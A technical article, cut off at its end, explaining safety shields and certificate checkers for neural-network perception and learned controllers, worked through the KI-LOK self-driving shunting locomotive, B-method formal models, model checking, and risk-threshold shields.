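# Safety shields and runtime certificate checkers for AI components in autonomous systems

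## How learned components fail in an autonomous system, and two ways to guard them

The learned components of an autonomous system are the parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that finds signals in camera images. Nobody can inspect such a network and establish that it will always be right, so engineers add a safety shield and a certificate checker, which work while the system runs to keep its mistakes from causing accidents. A safety shield sits between the controller and the machine and lets through only actions that are safe according to a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings whose properties a computer can prove or check. A certificate checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a report about the surroundings, such as "stop signal ahead", by testing the evidence that came with it.

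### The control loop

An autonomous train, car or drone repeats the same cycle. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners (LiDAR) produce raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into statements about the world, such as that there is a person on the track or a signal 40 metres ahead. These statements feed the state estimate, the system's current record of where it is, how fast it is moving and what is around it. The controller picks an action based on that estimate, and the motors and brakes carry it out. The machine moves, and the sensors take new readings of a slightly different scene.

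Learned components can be in perception, in the controller, or in both. They are hard to avoid in perception. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a self-driving car needs neural networks to detect pedestrians in ordinary camera images, because no other method supplies that information. A learned controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a program may still choose an unsafe action after training, even when it is only applying what it has learned. Perception errors affect more of the system than controller errors do, because every later step in the loop uses the state estimate as if it were correct.

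### Two signals in a shunting yard

Much of the evidence on combining the two safeguards comes from one case study, a self-driving locomotive in a shunting yard, where railways sort and assemble freight trains. The rail company Thales supplied the case study to KI-LOK, a German research project on testing and certifying AI components in trains. A camera-based network must detect obstacles and read trackside signals, and a rule-based steering system uses its reports to decide whether the locomotive should move.

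The two signals that matter most here are Sh0, which means stop, and Sh1, which means the track is free and the locomotive may pass. They look very similar because both show a pair of half-circles, level on Sh0 and tilted by 45 degrees on Sh1.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, sort the network's possible results into four kinds. The network can correctly report a sign or correctly report nothing. It can also give a false positive, by reporting a sign that is not there or the wrong sign, or a false negative, by missing a sign that is there. The severity of an error depends on which signal it concerns.

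| | Permission signal (Sh1) | Stop signal (Sh0) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The locomotive drives on where it may have to stop: a collision is possible | The locomotive halts for no reason |
| False negative | Usually harmless: it waits, or passes a signal that allowed it to pass | The locomotive runs past a stop signal: a collision is possible |

A Sh0 that the network classifies as Sh1 belongs in two cells, because it is both a false permission and a missed stop. The "usually" in the lower left cell covers the case in which the signal changes back to stop before the locomotive reaches it. The whole lower row depends on how the steering system is designed to respond when perception reports nothing. If it treats the absence of a report as a clear track, the locomotive will run past every missed stop signal, but if it treats it as a stop order, the locomotive will never leave its starting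 position unless the system has some way to determine where signals should be.

### Why testing or proving the network does not settle the matter

In a trial with a single automatic shunting locomotive, ProRail (2023), the Dutch rail infrastructure manager, achieved fairly accurate obstacle recognition, but overhanging grass and a low sun degraded the sensing, and the system had to learn every location and type of signal separately. Ferreira and colleagues would call the grass and sun a covariate shift, because the image looks different from those in training but the scene has the same meaning. They also describe objects that belong to no category the network knows (a dog crossing the road, for a network trained without dogs), familiar objects in odd conditions (an overturned truck), and deliberate attacks, such as black lines painted on the road to imitate lane markings. Networks also make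 mistakes on images just like those they were trained on. The rest of the system cannot rely on the network's own confidence score as a warning in any of these cases, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

One response is to test until the error rate is known to be low enough. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet kills fewer people than human drivers, whose rate is roughly one death per 100 million miles. A short calculation gives a number of similar size. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, which at one death per 100 million miles means about 300 million miles without a fatality. A large fleet can eventually drive that far. The paper also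 raises a more serious problem, which is that any change to the code invalidates the statistics, and developers change the code constantly.

The same problem arises in railways. Roßbach and Leuschel explain that a fully automatic train must perform better than a human driver, so each safety function has a tolerable hazard rate, an upper limit on how often it may fail. AI models are typically not accurate enough to stay within that limit.

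The other response is mathematical proof, which takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. For a perception network, the main obstacle is that a proof needs a statement of what the program should do, and no such statement exists for "recognises a person on the track". Engineers train a network because they cannot write the rule down. The KI-LOK team at Düsseldorf reached this conclusion early. In their final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) hold that mathematics cannot express the correctness of obstacle detection. They therefore modelled only the parts of the system around the network, including the braking decision, and relied on tests and robustness checks for the network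 itself.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers faced a milder form of this problem long before neural networks, with controllers too complicated to verify. They paired each one with a simple, trustworthy mechanism that could override it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller delivers highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions, while a secondary controller, built on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

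The benefit is a smaller trusted base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Everything else can fail without making the system unsafe. In encrypted messaging, for example, if the encryption and decryption programs at the two ends are correct, an unreliable or hostile network between them cannot expose the message. Claiming this benefit requires showing that the trusted parts are sufficient for safety and that a fault elsewhere cannot disable them.

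The Simplex architecture is the general form of the idea. It runs an unverified high-performance controller and a verified conservative controller in parallel, and a decision module switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms needed to decide when to switch. A state is admissible if it violates no safety constraint, and recoverable if the conservative controller could take over at that moment and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states form the recovery region, which is smaller than the set of admissible states because a system with inertia cannot stop instantly.

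Suppose a locomotive approaches a stop signal at 5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second (invented but reasonable figures). Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, which comes to 25 metres. At 20 metres from the signal, the state is still admissible because the locomotive has not passed the signal, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the overrun. The decision module must therefore switch to braking at least 25 metres before the signal. In practice it must switch earlier, because it acts only at intervals. If it acts once a second, the locomotive covers another 5 metres between decisions, so the limit becomes 30 metres. Designers commonly handle this by shrinking the recovery region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long one control step lasts.

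For a real machine, the region is much harder to work out than v²/2b, and Simplex research is still largely about this problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that switching rules computed in advance need almost no computation at runtime but can be overcautious, while methods that work out the reachable states at runtime need computing time and a stored safe plan in case they don't finish in time. Returning control to the advanced controller is a separate problem. Phan, Grosu and colleagues observe in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design the conservative controller keeps control for good once it has taken over, so a single needless alarm ends the mission. Their version lets the advanced controller return and retrains it on its mistakes.

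Suppose the network reads the stop signal as a permission signal. The decision module looks for the next stop signal, finds none, and correctly concludes from its input that there is no need to brake. The switching logic has not failed. Simplex and similar designs convert raw sensor data into controller inputs outside the safety controller, so, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the conversion belongs to the trusted base, the set of parts that must not fail. This was acceptable for a 747 control law fed by conventional instruments. In a locomotive or a car, however, the trusted base then includes the network, which is the least trustworthy component in the system.

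Jackson and colleagues considered fixing this by giving the simple controller its own, simpler perception, but abandoned the idea. Their example is a LiDAR monitor in falling snow. If the monitor counts snowflakes as obstacles, the car brakes unnecessarily. If it discards them with a crude filter, it may discard a real obstacle too. A filter good enough to tell them apart would again be complicated software, and probably impossible to verify.

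### Two safeguards, two questions

The shield and the checker divide the problem at the state estimate, with the shield handling what comes after it. Taking the reported state as true, the shield uses the formal model to determine whether the proposed action is safe, given everything the surroundings might do next, and blocks or replaces the action if it is not. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of both the model and the reported state. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Any unqualified claim that a shielded system is safe therefore rests on the perfect-perception assumption, which is that the state reported to the shield is the true one.

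The checker works at an earlier stage, testing whether the evidence supports the learned component's report. The component must supply a certificate with each output, such as the camera image and the supposed location of the sign in it. Checking the certificate is far easier than finding the sign. Finding a small sign in a cluttered yard takes a neural network, but a short piece of conventional image processing can confirm that a given patch of the image contains two half-circles at the right angle, and engineers can test and perhaps verify that code. For positive reports, the trusted base then no longer includes the network, though it still includes the sensors and brakes. The checker can still pass a wrong report if an image meets the written description of a sign without showing that sign (a false acceptance), or reject a correct one if the image of a real sign is too dark or badly cropped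 to meet the description (a false rejection).

Neither safeguard can replace the other. When the network reads Sh0 as Sh1, a shield that relies on the report lets the locomotive proceed, but a checker can catch the error because the half-circles are at the wrong angle. When the network reads Sh0 correctly but the controller proposes to drive on, the certificate is valid and only the shield can stop the locomotive. If the network misses the Sh0 altogether, there is no certificate to check, but a shield can still help if its model contains a map. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) therefore assigns false positives to the checker and false negatives to the shield, which has the signal positions and stops the train where a signal should be visible but perception has reported none.

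When the checker rejects a correct report of a stop signal, the steering system receives no report, just as if the network had missed the signal. Each false rejection by the checker therefore becomes a false negative that the shield must handle.

### Observing and correcting

Both safeguards are runtime monitors, which are mechanisms that observe a system while it runs. The literature distinguishes runtime verification from runtime enforcement. Runtime verification compares the system's behavior with a stated property and produces a verdict. For example, a recorder that logs "passed a stop signal at 14:02" detects the violation but does not prevent it. Runtime enforcement changes the system's behavior before the violation happens. A shield is enforcement by definition. A checker on its own only produces a verdict, but it becomes part of an enforcement mechanism when the system responds to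 a rejected report by discarding it or braking.

Enforcement needs a fallback action to take in place of the forbidden one. Much of the safety argument depends on this fallback, though this is not always stated. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking and landing. A shunting locomotive can nearly always stop, and stopping is nearly always safe, so mistakes are less dangerous when these ideas are tried in a rail yard. When an expected sign is missing, Roßbach and Leuschel suggest either triggering the emergency brake or proceeding as if a Sh0 sign were there. An aircraft has no equivalent of standing still, and on a motorway an emergency stop with no obstacle ahead is itself a hazard. Jackson and colleagues doubt that handing over to the human driver is much better, since people who have nothing to do stop paying attention.

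### When these ideas appeared

Könighofer and colleagues place shields within supervisory control theory, the study of how one controller may disable certain actions of another, citing work from 1987. Runtime verification got its name from a workshop in 2001. Shields under that name first appeared in 2015, for reactive systems (programs that respond continually to inputs), and researchers began applying them to reinforcement learning in 2018. Jackson and colleagues proposed certified control, the architecture behind the certificate checker, in 2021, the year KI-LOK began. Roßbach and Leuschel applied it to railway signs in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023). In 2024, Gruteser and colleagues tested that checker together with a shield in a simulated shunting yard, where the pair let through more dangerous situations than the shield alone.

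## Writing the formal model and the safety requirements

A shield can block a dangerous action only if its formal model includes the danger. If the model leaves out derailers (devices that deliberately throw a runaway vehicle off the track), the shield will let a locomotive drive over one. The first step is therefore to decide what goes into the model. The KI-LOK shunting yard is a good example because *A Formal Model of Train Control with AI-Based Obstacle Detection* (Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, its requirements and the results of checking it.

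### From hazards to requirements

Thales gave the project a mission order that requires the locomotive to drive from track 347 to a wagon on track 855 and stop where it can couple. On the way, it must recognise signals, points (the movable rails at a junction), derailers, brake shoes and people. The hazards of this trip are derailing, entering a blocked section, and hitting a wagon or a person.

A computer can check only some of the requirements that came with the order. REC1-5 requires perception to recognise signals, points, derailers, wagons and persons better than a human does, which no formula can express. The paper words SAF1-5 as one combined requirement, which a computer can check. If perception correctly recognises point positions, stop signals, derailers and obstacles, the train must not enter a safety-critical state, meaning any of the hazards above. Both parts translate into conditions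 on the model's variables. The "if" part is the perfect-perception assumption, which is therefore included in the requirement.

PROP1 requires dangerous situations to occur less often than with human drivers. To make this testable, the team provisionally set a threshold of 99.9% safe runs, or at most one accident in a thousand runs.

### Variables, events, guards and invariants

The team wrote the model in the B method, a formal language based on set theory and first-order logic. About 30% of the world's communication-based train control systems contain software developed with B. Lecomte and Germain (2026) note in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* that the European standard for railway software, EN 50716, now highly recommends formal methods at every safety level.

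A B model has variables, which describe the current state, and events, which change it. Each event has a guard, a condition that must hold for the event to occur. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state. The following example is a simplified paraphrase for a single straight track, not the project's own code.

```
VARIABLES   front, rear    the two ends of the train, in metres along the track
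            obstacles      where people and wagons really are
            seen           where perception has reported them
            allowed        how far forward the steering system permits the train to go

EVENT       move_forward(d)
  WHEN      d > 0  and  d ≤ allowed
  THEN      front := front + d
            rear := rear + d
            allowed := allowed − d

INVARIANT   no obstacle lies between rear and front + allowed
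```

Suppose the front of the train is at 100 metres, a wagon stands at 130 metres, and `allowed` is 25. The track is clear up to 125 metres, so the invariant holds. If the train moves 10 metres, its front is at 110 and `allowed` drops to 15, so their sum is still 125. Every permitted move leaves this sum unchanged, so none can break the invariant.

A simpler invariant, that no obstacle lies under the train, would not be enough. It holds when a train has permission to drive 40 metres and a wagon is 30 metres ahead, but the train's next move can make it false. The Simplex designs likewise distinguish states that are only admissible from those that are also recoverable.

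Two other events can still break the invariant. The steering system calculates `allowed` from `seen`, so if perception has missed the wagon, the permitted distance may be too long. A person may also step onto the track just in front of the train. To prove the invariant, the modeller has to add a guard to each event. The steering system updates `allowed` only when `seen` contains every real obstacle ahead, and people step onto the track only beyond the permitted distance. These guards look just like `d ≤ allowed`, which a shield can enforce by refusing the move, but nobody can enforce these two. They are assumptions about the surroundings, and the modeller should record each one, because the safety claim fails wherever one of them is false.

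### The shunting-yard model

The real model consists of several B machines, modules that build on each other. Environment holds the track layout, the train, signals, points, derailers and obstacles, with events that switch a signal or move a point. Vision holds the perception system's reports, which Control uses to calculate how far the train may move forwards and backwards. A machine called Rangierfahrt (German for "shunting movement") moves the train subject only to physical limits, and Rangierfahrt_KI refines it by adding a guard that each move must stay within the distance Control allows. The last machine fills in the layout of the actual yard.

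Leuschel and colleagues treat the neural network as a black box and model only its output, with an event for each kind of output. In their 2024 follow-up, Gruteser and colleagues call the signal events VIS_DetectCorrectSignal, VIS_DetectWrongStopSignal and VIS_DetectWrongPermissionSignal. The two "wrong" events cover false positives, but a false negative has no event of its own. If the network detects nothing, no event occurs in Vision, and the train continues to act on the last information it had.

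Because the model includes these errors, it also includes accidents. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues let invariants fail when perception is wrong to study the consequences of each mistake, whereas modellers normally treat a broken invariant as a fault to remove. They replayed 24 versions of the mission, one correct and 23 in which perception missed or misread something. If perception missed both the stop signal and a moving point, the train derailed. If it recognised the point but missed the signal, the train entered a section where a collision was possible. If it recognised the signal but missed the point, nothing dangerous happened, because in this yard the signal always shows stop while the point is moving. A team with limited time to improve the detector could reasonably start with stop signals.

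### What the model checker showed

ProB is a model checker for B. It starts from the initial state, tries every event whose guard holds, and repeats this for each new state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. The full yard model is too large for this. The distance of a move is a free choice, which alone allows up to 200 moves in either direction from each position, and a brake shoe can lie anywhere on the track.

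The team therefore checked reduced models, in which the train only drives forwards, always by the same distance, and knows where the signals and points are. The models leave out brake shoes and border signs, and they differ in which errors the perception system can make.

| Reduced model | Errors in what perception reports | States | Transitions | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | None, though it can still miss things | 269,153 | 2,240,046 | 6.8 min | 1.3 GB |
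| + WS | Wrong signals | 480,409 | 5,403,158 | 12.3 min | 2.6 GB |
| + WP | Wrong signals and point positions | 807,001 | 10,733,462 | 23.4 min | 4.8 GB |
| + WP_DT | As above, and the train also changes its believed route to match the wrong point position | over 16.7 million | over 185 million | over 530 min | over 80 GB (stopped) |

On the first three, ProB verified a version of the safety requirement written in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. In this version, the train never reaches a safety-critical state if every forward move in the run comes directly after a step in which the steering system updated its decision, with all signals, points and obstacles and the track ahead correctly detected.

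This result shows that the steering logic does not drive the train into danger when given correct information. But A is a very strong condition, and the team thinks an AI system probably cannot meet it. The result is also limited because even one move on a wrong reading makes A false for the whole run. Safety is then not guaranteed for any part of that run, including the part before the mistake. A more useful property would guarantee safety at least until the first wrong reading.

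The word "directly" also means that the signal has no time to change between the reading and the move. In the 2024 experiment with a real detector, some of the dangerous runs began in that interval, when the signal returned to stop after the train had correctly read it as permission to move.

### How much detail to include

Adding a little detail to the model can greatly increase the number of states. The model in the last row of the table differs from the one above it only in that the train acts on its incorrect information about the route, yet it has at least twenty times as many states.

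A modeller can reduce the number of states by merging them. Suppose the model divides the track into 10-metre cells and treats a cell as blocked if anything stands in it. Everything the real train can hit is still in the model, so a proof of safety carries over to the real yard. However, the model also blocks track that is free. A wagon at 139 metres blocks the cell from 130 to 140, so a locomotive sent to couple to it has to stop 9 metres short and can never reach it.

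The reduced KI-LOK models save states the other way, by leaving things out. The mission order requires the locomotive to recognise brake shoes, but the checked models contain none, so ProB's result does not cover hitting one. It does not cover reversing either. These omissions are reasonable when looking for faults in the steering logic, provided that the list of assumptions includes them, because readers could otherwise easily take "verified" to apply to the whole yard.

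Leuschel and colleagues concluded that model checking could not realistically cover the complete model, and the project turned to simulation. Mathematical proof is another option, since a proof can cover all positions at once and might even hold for other track layouts. However, the 2023 model was not designed for proof, and the team expected to have to rewrite the model first.

### Finite, continuous and probabilistic models

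In the yard model, the train jumps from one position to another, and the number of states is finite, so the checker can list them all. This works well for signals, points and routes, which have only a few settings each, but less well for braking, because an event that moves the train by a distance d does not describe how the train slows down.

Continuous models describe this with differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a simple example in which a train must stop before a point e. At each decision the controller can either brake or accelerate, and it may accelerate only if

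x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between decisions. The second and third terms are the distance the train covers if it accelerates until the next decision. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. The locomotive in the earlier example has a speed of 5 metres per second, a braking rate of 0.5 and one decision per second. If we assume an acceleration of 0.3, it must be at least 33.2 metres from the signal. The earlier limit of 30 metres was for a locomotive that held its speed between decisions.

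The matching invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e, which means the train can always still stop in time. An engineer can prove it in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for such systems. The proof covers every position and speed and all positive values of A, B and T, which state-by-state checking could not do. But such proofs can need expert guidance, and this model contains only one train and one stopping point. Adding the yard's signals, points, derailers and people would make the proof much harder.

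Neither kind of model gives the probability of an outcome. If perception can make mistakes, a finite model shows only that an accident is possible. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each outcome. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues did this for the yard using SimB, a simulator built on ProB. They set the chance of reading a signal correctly at 99.9% within 20 distance units, 64.9% between 21 and 30, and 4.9% between 91 and 100. In statistical tests on the simulated runs, the system met the 99.9% target for safe runs. But the team made up the detection rates, as the paper states, so the tests show how to estimate accident rates from detection rates but provide little evidence about any real locomotive.

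A shield can combine these models, for example by using a finite model for routes and signals and a continuous one for braking distance. The modeller then has to define "position" and "stopped" the same way in both.

### How a wrong model shows itself

Errors in the model matter more once the model runs as part of the system, because they become errors in the shield. Vu's dissertation, *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (2025), describes a trained agent driving on a motorway while a B model defines at each moment which actions are safe.

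Writing the model itself exposes some errors. The Düsseldorf group and Thales found more than 40 errors in a new specification for the European Train Control System (ETCS) while modelling part of it, according to Leuschel and colleagues. The group also exports simulated runs as animated track diagrams that open in a web browser, so railway staff who cannot read B can look for behaviour that would never happen in a real yard.

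Other errors appear only in service, when something happens that the model rules out. It helps to write down what the failure of each assumption on the list would look like. Here are some examples from the shunting yard and the other systems above.

| Assumption | What it looks like when it is false |
|---|---|
| Signals stand where the map puts them | The camera keeps reporting a signal where the map has none, or finds none where the map has one |
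| A signal becomes visible within a known distance | Perception regularly reads a signal later than the model expects |
| A signal shows stop while the point behind it is moving | Perception reports a moving point behind a permission signal |
| The brakes reach the rate in the model | The measured deceleration is too low |
| Nobody steps onto the track within the permitted distance | A person first appears closer than that distance |

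Most of these signs could also mean that perception has made a mistake. Suppose a railway installs a new stop signal and nobody updates the map. The network detects the signal correctly, but the shield in the 2024 experiment would discard the detection as another false positive. That shield accepts signal detections only at known positions, because the network reports so many stop signs that do not exist. This rule lets the shield tolerate a bad detector, but it also makes the shield depend completely on the map. A sensible precaution would be to log discarded detections and send someone to inspect any place where they keep recurring.

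Bad track data is a familiar problem on the railways. In 2019 a high-speed train at La Milesse in France ran at 165 km/h through a set of points with a limit of 100 km/h. Lecomte and Germain report that French investigators then recommended using verification, testing and formal proof tools when evaluating ETCS data validation. In their own project, Lecomte and Germain write rules in the mathematical language of B and test track data against them. One rule requires two transponders of the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least 5 metres apart, and checking it takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database. Of 147 rules drawn from the ETCS specifications, they consider 43 checkable from trackside data alone and have written 22 so far. Full results on production data are still to come. Both work for CLEARSY, which makes the checking tool.

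Such rules catch data that contradicts itself or the specifications, but they cannot catch a consistent map that is out of date, like the one with the missing signal. Someone has to compare the map with the track to find that kind of error.

### Shields that adjust their model

An engineer who does not know how well a locomotive will brake has to assume the worst, which makes the shield stop the locomotive too early every time. Feng and colleagues start the shield with worst-case assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. In their example, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. A braking command of u = −B therefore slows the locomotive at a rate of θB − φ. Substituting a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ gives a minimum braking rate that the shield can use.

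In an invented example, the locomotive travels at 5 metres per second and has a nominal braking rate of 0.5. If the initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.05, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.25 and the shield must allow 50 metres to stop. If measurements then raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.02, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.43 and the stopping distance falls to 29 metres.

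Measurements are noisy, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total chance of failure, such as one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. Averaging several measurements gives a tighter bound for the same risk. The program that weights the measurements must choose the weights without using the measured values, and the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle. These rules prevent the system from measuring the brakes ten times and keeping only the most favorable result.

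The guarantee holds only if the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the formula θu + φ is correct, and θ and φ stay constant. The bounds can only tighten, so if the locomotive runs from dry rails onto wet leaves, the shield keeps using the braking it measured on the dry rails. A second version of the example allows the slope to vary along the track, but the engineer must know the steepest possible slope and how much it can change per metre.

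Other adaptive methods assume that disturbances stay within a fixed range, assume that the real environment matches one of a finite list of models, or learn the unknown behaviour with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique. Feng and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that the first two approaches can represent too few kinds of uncertainty and that Gaussian-process methods give no complete guarantee under assumptions an engineer can easily check.

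*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield for surroundings that change. The shield corrects the commands of a traffic-light controller at a junction. Its model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A state consists of the number of cars waiting on each road and the controller's latest command. The shield first treats all possible next states as equally likely, then updates its estimates by counting how often each one occurs. With four possible next states and a starting count of one for each, seeing the same one six times in a row raises its estimated probability from 1/4 to 7/10. To keep the model small, the shield treats all queues above a certain length as the same, and it raises that limit if long queues turn out to be common. It recalculates which commands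 to correct at regular intervals, so it can respond when an accident on the motorway sends traffic through the city.

This method requires the set of possible next states in advance and learns only their probabilities. Its shield minimises a long-run average that combines traffic delays with a penalty for overriding the controller. This objective suits a junction where the worst outcome in the model is a long queue, but not a locomotive, which could have an excellent average and still run past a stop signal once a year.

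## Computing which actions the shield allows

A shield needs a list of allowed actions for every state in the model. As in the Simplex designs, an action belongs on the list only if the system can still stay safe afterwards.

### A game against the surroundings

Designers commonly treat the problem as a two-player game. In each turn the system picks an action, and then the environment responds, for example with a gust of wind or a signal that changes to stop. The model defines which responses are possible but not how likely they are, so the designer assumes the worst one every time. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if every possible response to it leads to a state in the winning region.

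Könighofer and colleagues require a shield of this kind to keep the system in the winning region and to allow every action that keeps it there. Without the second requirement, a shield that never let the locomotive move would be acceptable.

Some safety rules are about the order of events, such as sounding the horn before moving off. The designer adds a state variable that records whether the horn has sounded. A state in which the vehicle is moving and that variable is false can then be treated like any other unsafe state.

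The computation starts from the accidents and works backwards.

1. Put all unsafe states into a set D, the dangerous states.
2. For each state outside D, check each action. The action fails if at least one response to it leads into D. If all the actions fail, add the state to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. The states outside D form the winning region. In each of them, allow the actions that did not fail.

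The procedure must end, because D only grows and the number of states is finite. The final D is a fixed point, meaning that another round of step 2 leaves it unchanged. To avoid rescanning the whole model in each round, a program can keep a count of each state's remaining good actions and, when a state enters D, update the counts only for the states that lead to it. The running time is then proportional to the size of the model's graph.

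### A locomotive braking for a signal

Suppose a locomotive is d cells before a stop signal and moves at speed v, which can be 0, 1 or 2. In each step, its controller chooses a new speed v′, which differs from v by at most 1, and the locomotive then moves v′ cells. It may stop at the signal (d = 0), but any state with d below 0 is unsafe.

In the first round, the only state that enters D is d = 0 at v = 2, because the locomotive can slow only to 1, which takes it one cell past the signal. The second round adds any state from which every action leads past the signal or to that state. There are none, because a locomotive that could reach it by moving 2 cells could also have chosen speed 1, so the computation ends. With a top speed of 3, the computation would need another round. The first round would also add d = 0 and d = 1 at speed 3, and the second would add d = 2 at speed 3, from which the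 hardest braking leads to the dangerous state at speed 2.

A formula gives the same answer. A locomotive at speed v that slows by one in each step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells before it stops, so a state is safe if d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Choosing v′ uses v′ cells and leaves the locomotive at speed v′, so the shield allows the action if d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ − 1)/2, which simplifies to d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The shield therefore always allows a new speed of 0 when the locomotive can reach it, while a new speed of 1 requires at least one cell and a new speed of 2 requires at least three.

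| Cells to the signal | Allowed new speeds at v = 0 | at v = 1 | at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 or 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

At v = 2, the locomotive may hold its speed at d = 3, since it can then slow to 1 and stop exactly at the signal. At d = 2 the shield blocks holding speed, and at d = 0 no action is safe. If the model is right, a locomotive that starts in the winning region never reaches d = 0 at this speed. In reality it still could, for example if the signal changed to stop just in front of it and the model had ruled that out.

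So far the surroundings have had no moves in the game. Suppose they can now make a moving locomotive slide one cell further than intended, because the rails may be slippery. Slowing from speed 2 to 1 can then use up two cells, so a state at speed 2 is safe only if d ≥ 2. Holding speed 2 can use up three cells and must leave two, so the shield allows it only if d ≥ 5. The shield blocks holding speed 2 at d = 3 and d = 4 even if slides are very rare, because the game doesn't account for how likely a slide is.

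This can make the game useless. If the model lets a person step in front of the locomotive at any moment, the winning region contains only states in which the locomotive stands still. The designer can rule out such events by assumption, as the guards in the yard model do, or assign them probabilities.

### Measuring the risk of an action

When the model includes probabilities, it is a Markov decision process (MDP), like the one behind the traffic-light shield. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps after it, assuming the system takes the safest available action at every later step. The number n is called the lookahead.

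The calculation looks only n steps ahead because almost any small risk becomes a certainty over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting n to the length of the mission or the time a safety procedure takes.

Let x(s, k) be the smallest probability of an accident within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0, and

x(s, k) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, k − 1)

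where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A program fills in the values for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on up to n. The risk of action a in state s is then Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, n). The work grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the lookahead.

Suppose that each time the locomotive tries to slow down, it fails with probability 0.1 and keeps its speed for that step. This figure is invented and would mean a very poor brake. At speed 1 and d = 0, the risk of an accident when trying to stop is 10%. At d = 1 it is 1%, because the brakes would have to fail twice. At speed 2 and d = 3, slowing to speed 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the locomotive at d = 2, where the risk is 0.1% because the brakes would have to fail three times in a row. If slowing fails, the locomotive is at d = 1 and still at speed 2, where the risk is 19%.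 The total risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.19, or about 2%.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), instead describes a shield that compares each action's risk with the lowest risk of any action in that state. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than this lowest risk, where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 1 only the safest actions are allowed.

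The table shows both rules for the locomotive at speed 2, with a lookahead of ten steps.

| Cells to the signal | Risk if it brakes | Risk if it holds speed | Absolute shield, λ = 0.01 | Relative shield, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | blocks both | allows both |
| 1 | 19% | 100% | blocks both | allows braking |
| 3 | 2.0% | 19% | blocks both | allows braking |
| 4 | 1.1% | 10.9% | blocks both | allows braking |
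| 5 | 0.20% | 2.0% | allows braking | allows braking |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.20% | allows both | allows braking |

At d = 4 the absolute shield blocks braking, which makes no sense for a real locomotive because the alternative is ten times worse. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule to avoid such cases. Their shield always allows the safest action, so the system always has at least one allowed action.

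A relative limit allows more risk in more dangerous states. In a state where the best action has a risk of 50%, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action that is certain to cause an accident. Such a rule can't limit the risk of a whole run, because the system may keep arriving in states where even the best action is dangerous. Far from danger, the rule can be too strict. At d = 20, the locomotive's risk from holding speed is about one in a billion, but braking is ten times safer, so the relative shield requires braking. Jansen and colleagues provide a way to relax δ during operation when the system stops making progress.

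Both rules require someone to choose a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. With an absolute threshold of zero, the drone learned a long route around the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it learned to fly between them, slightly farther from the walls than a drone trained without a shield.

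### What an absolute threshold guarantees

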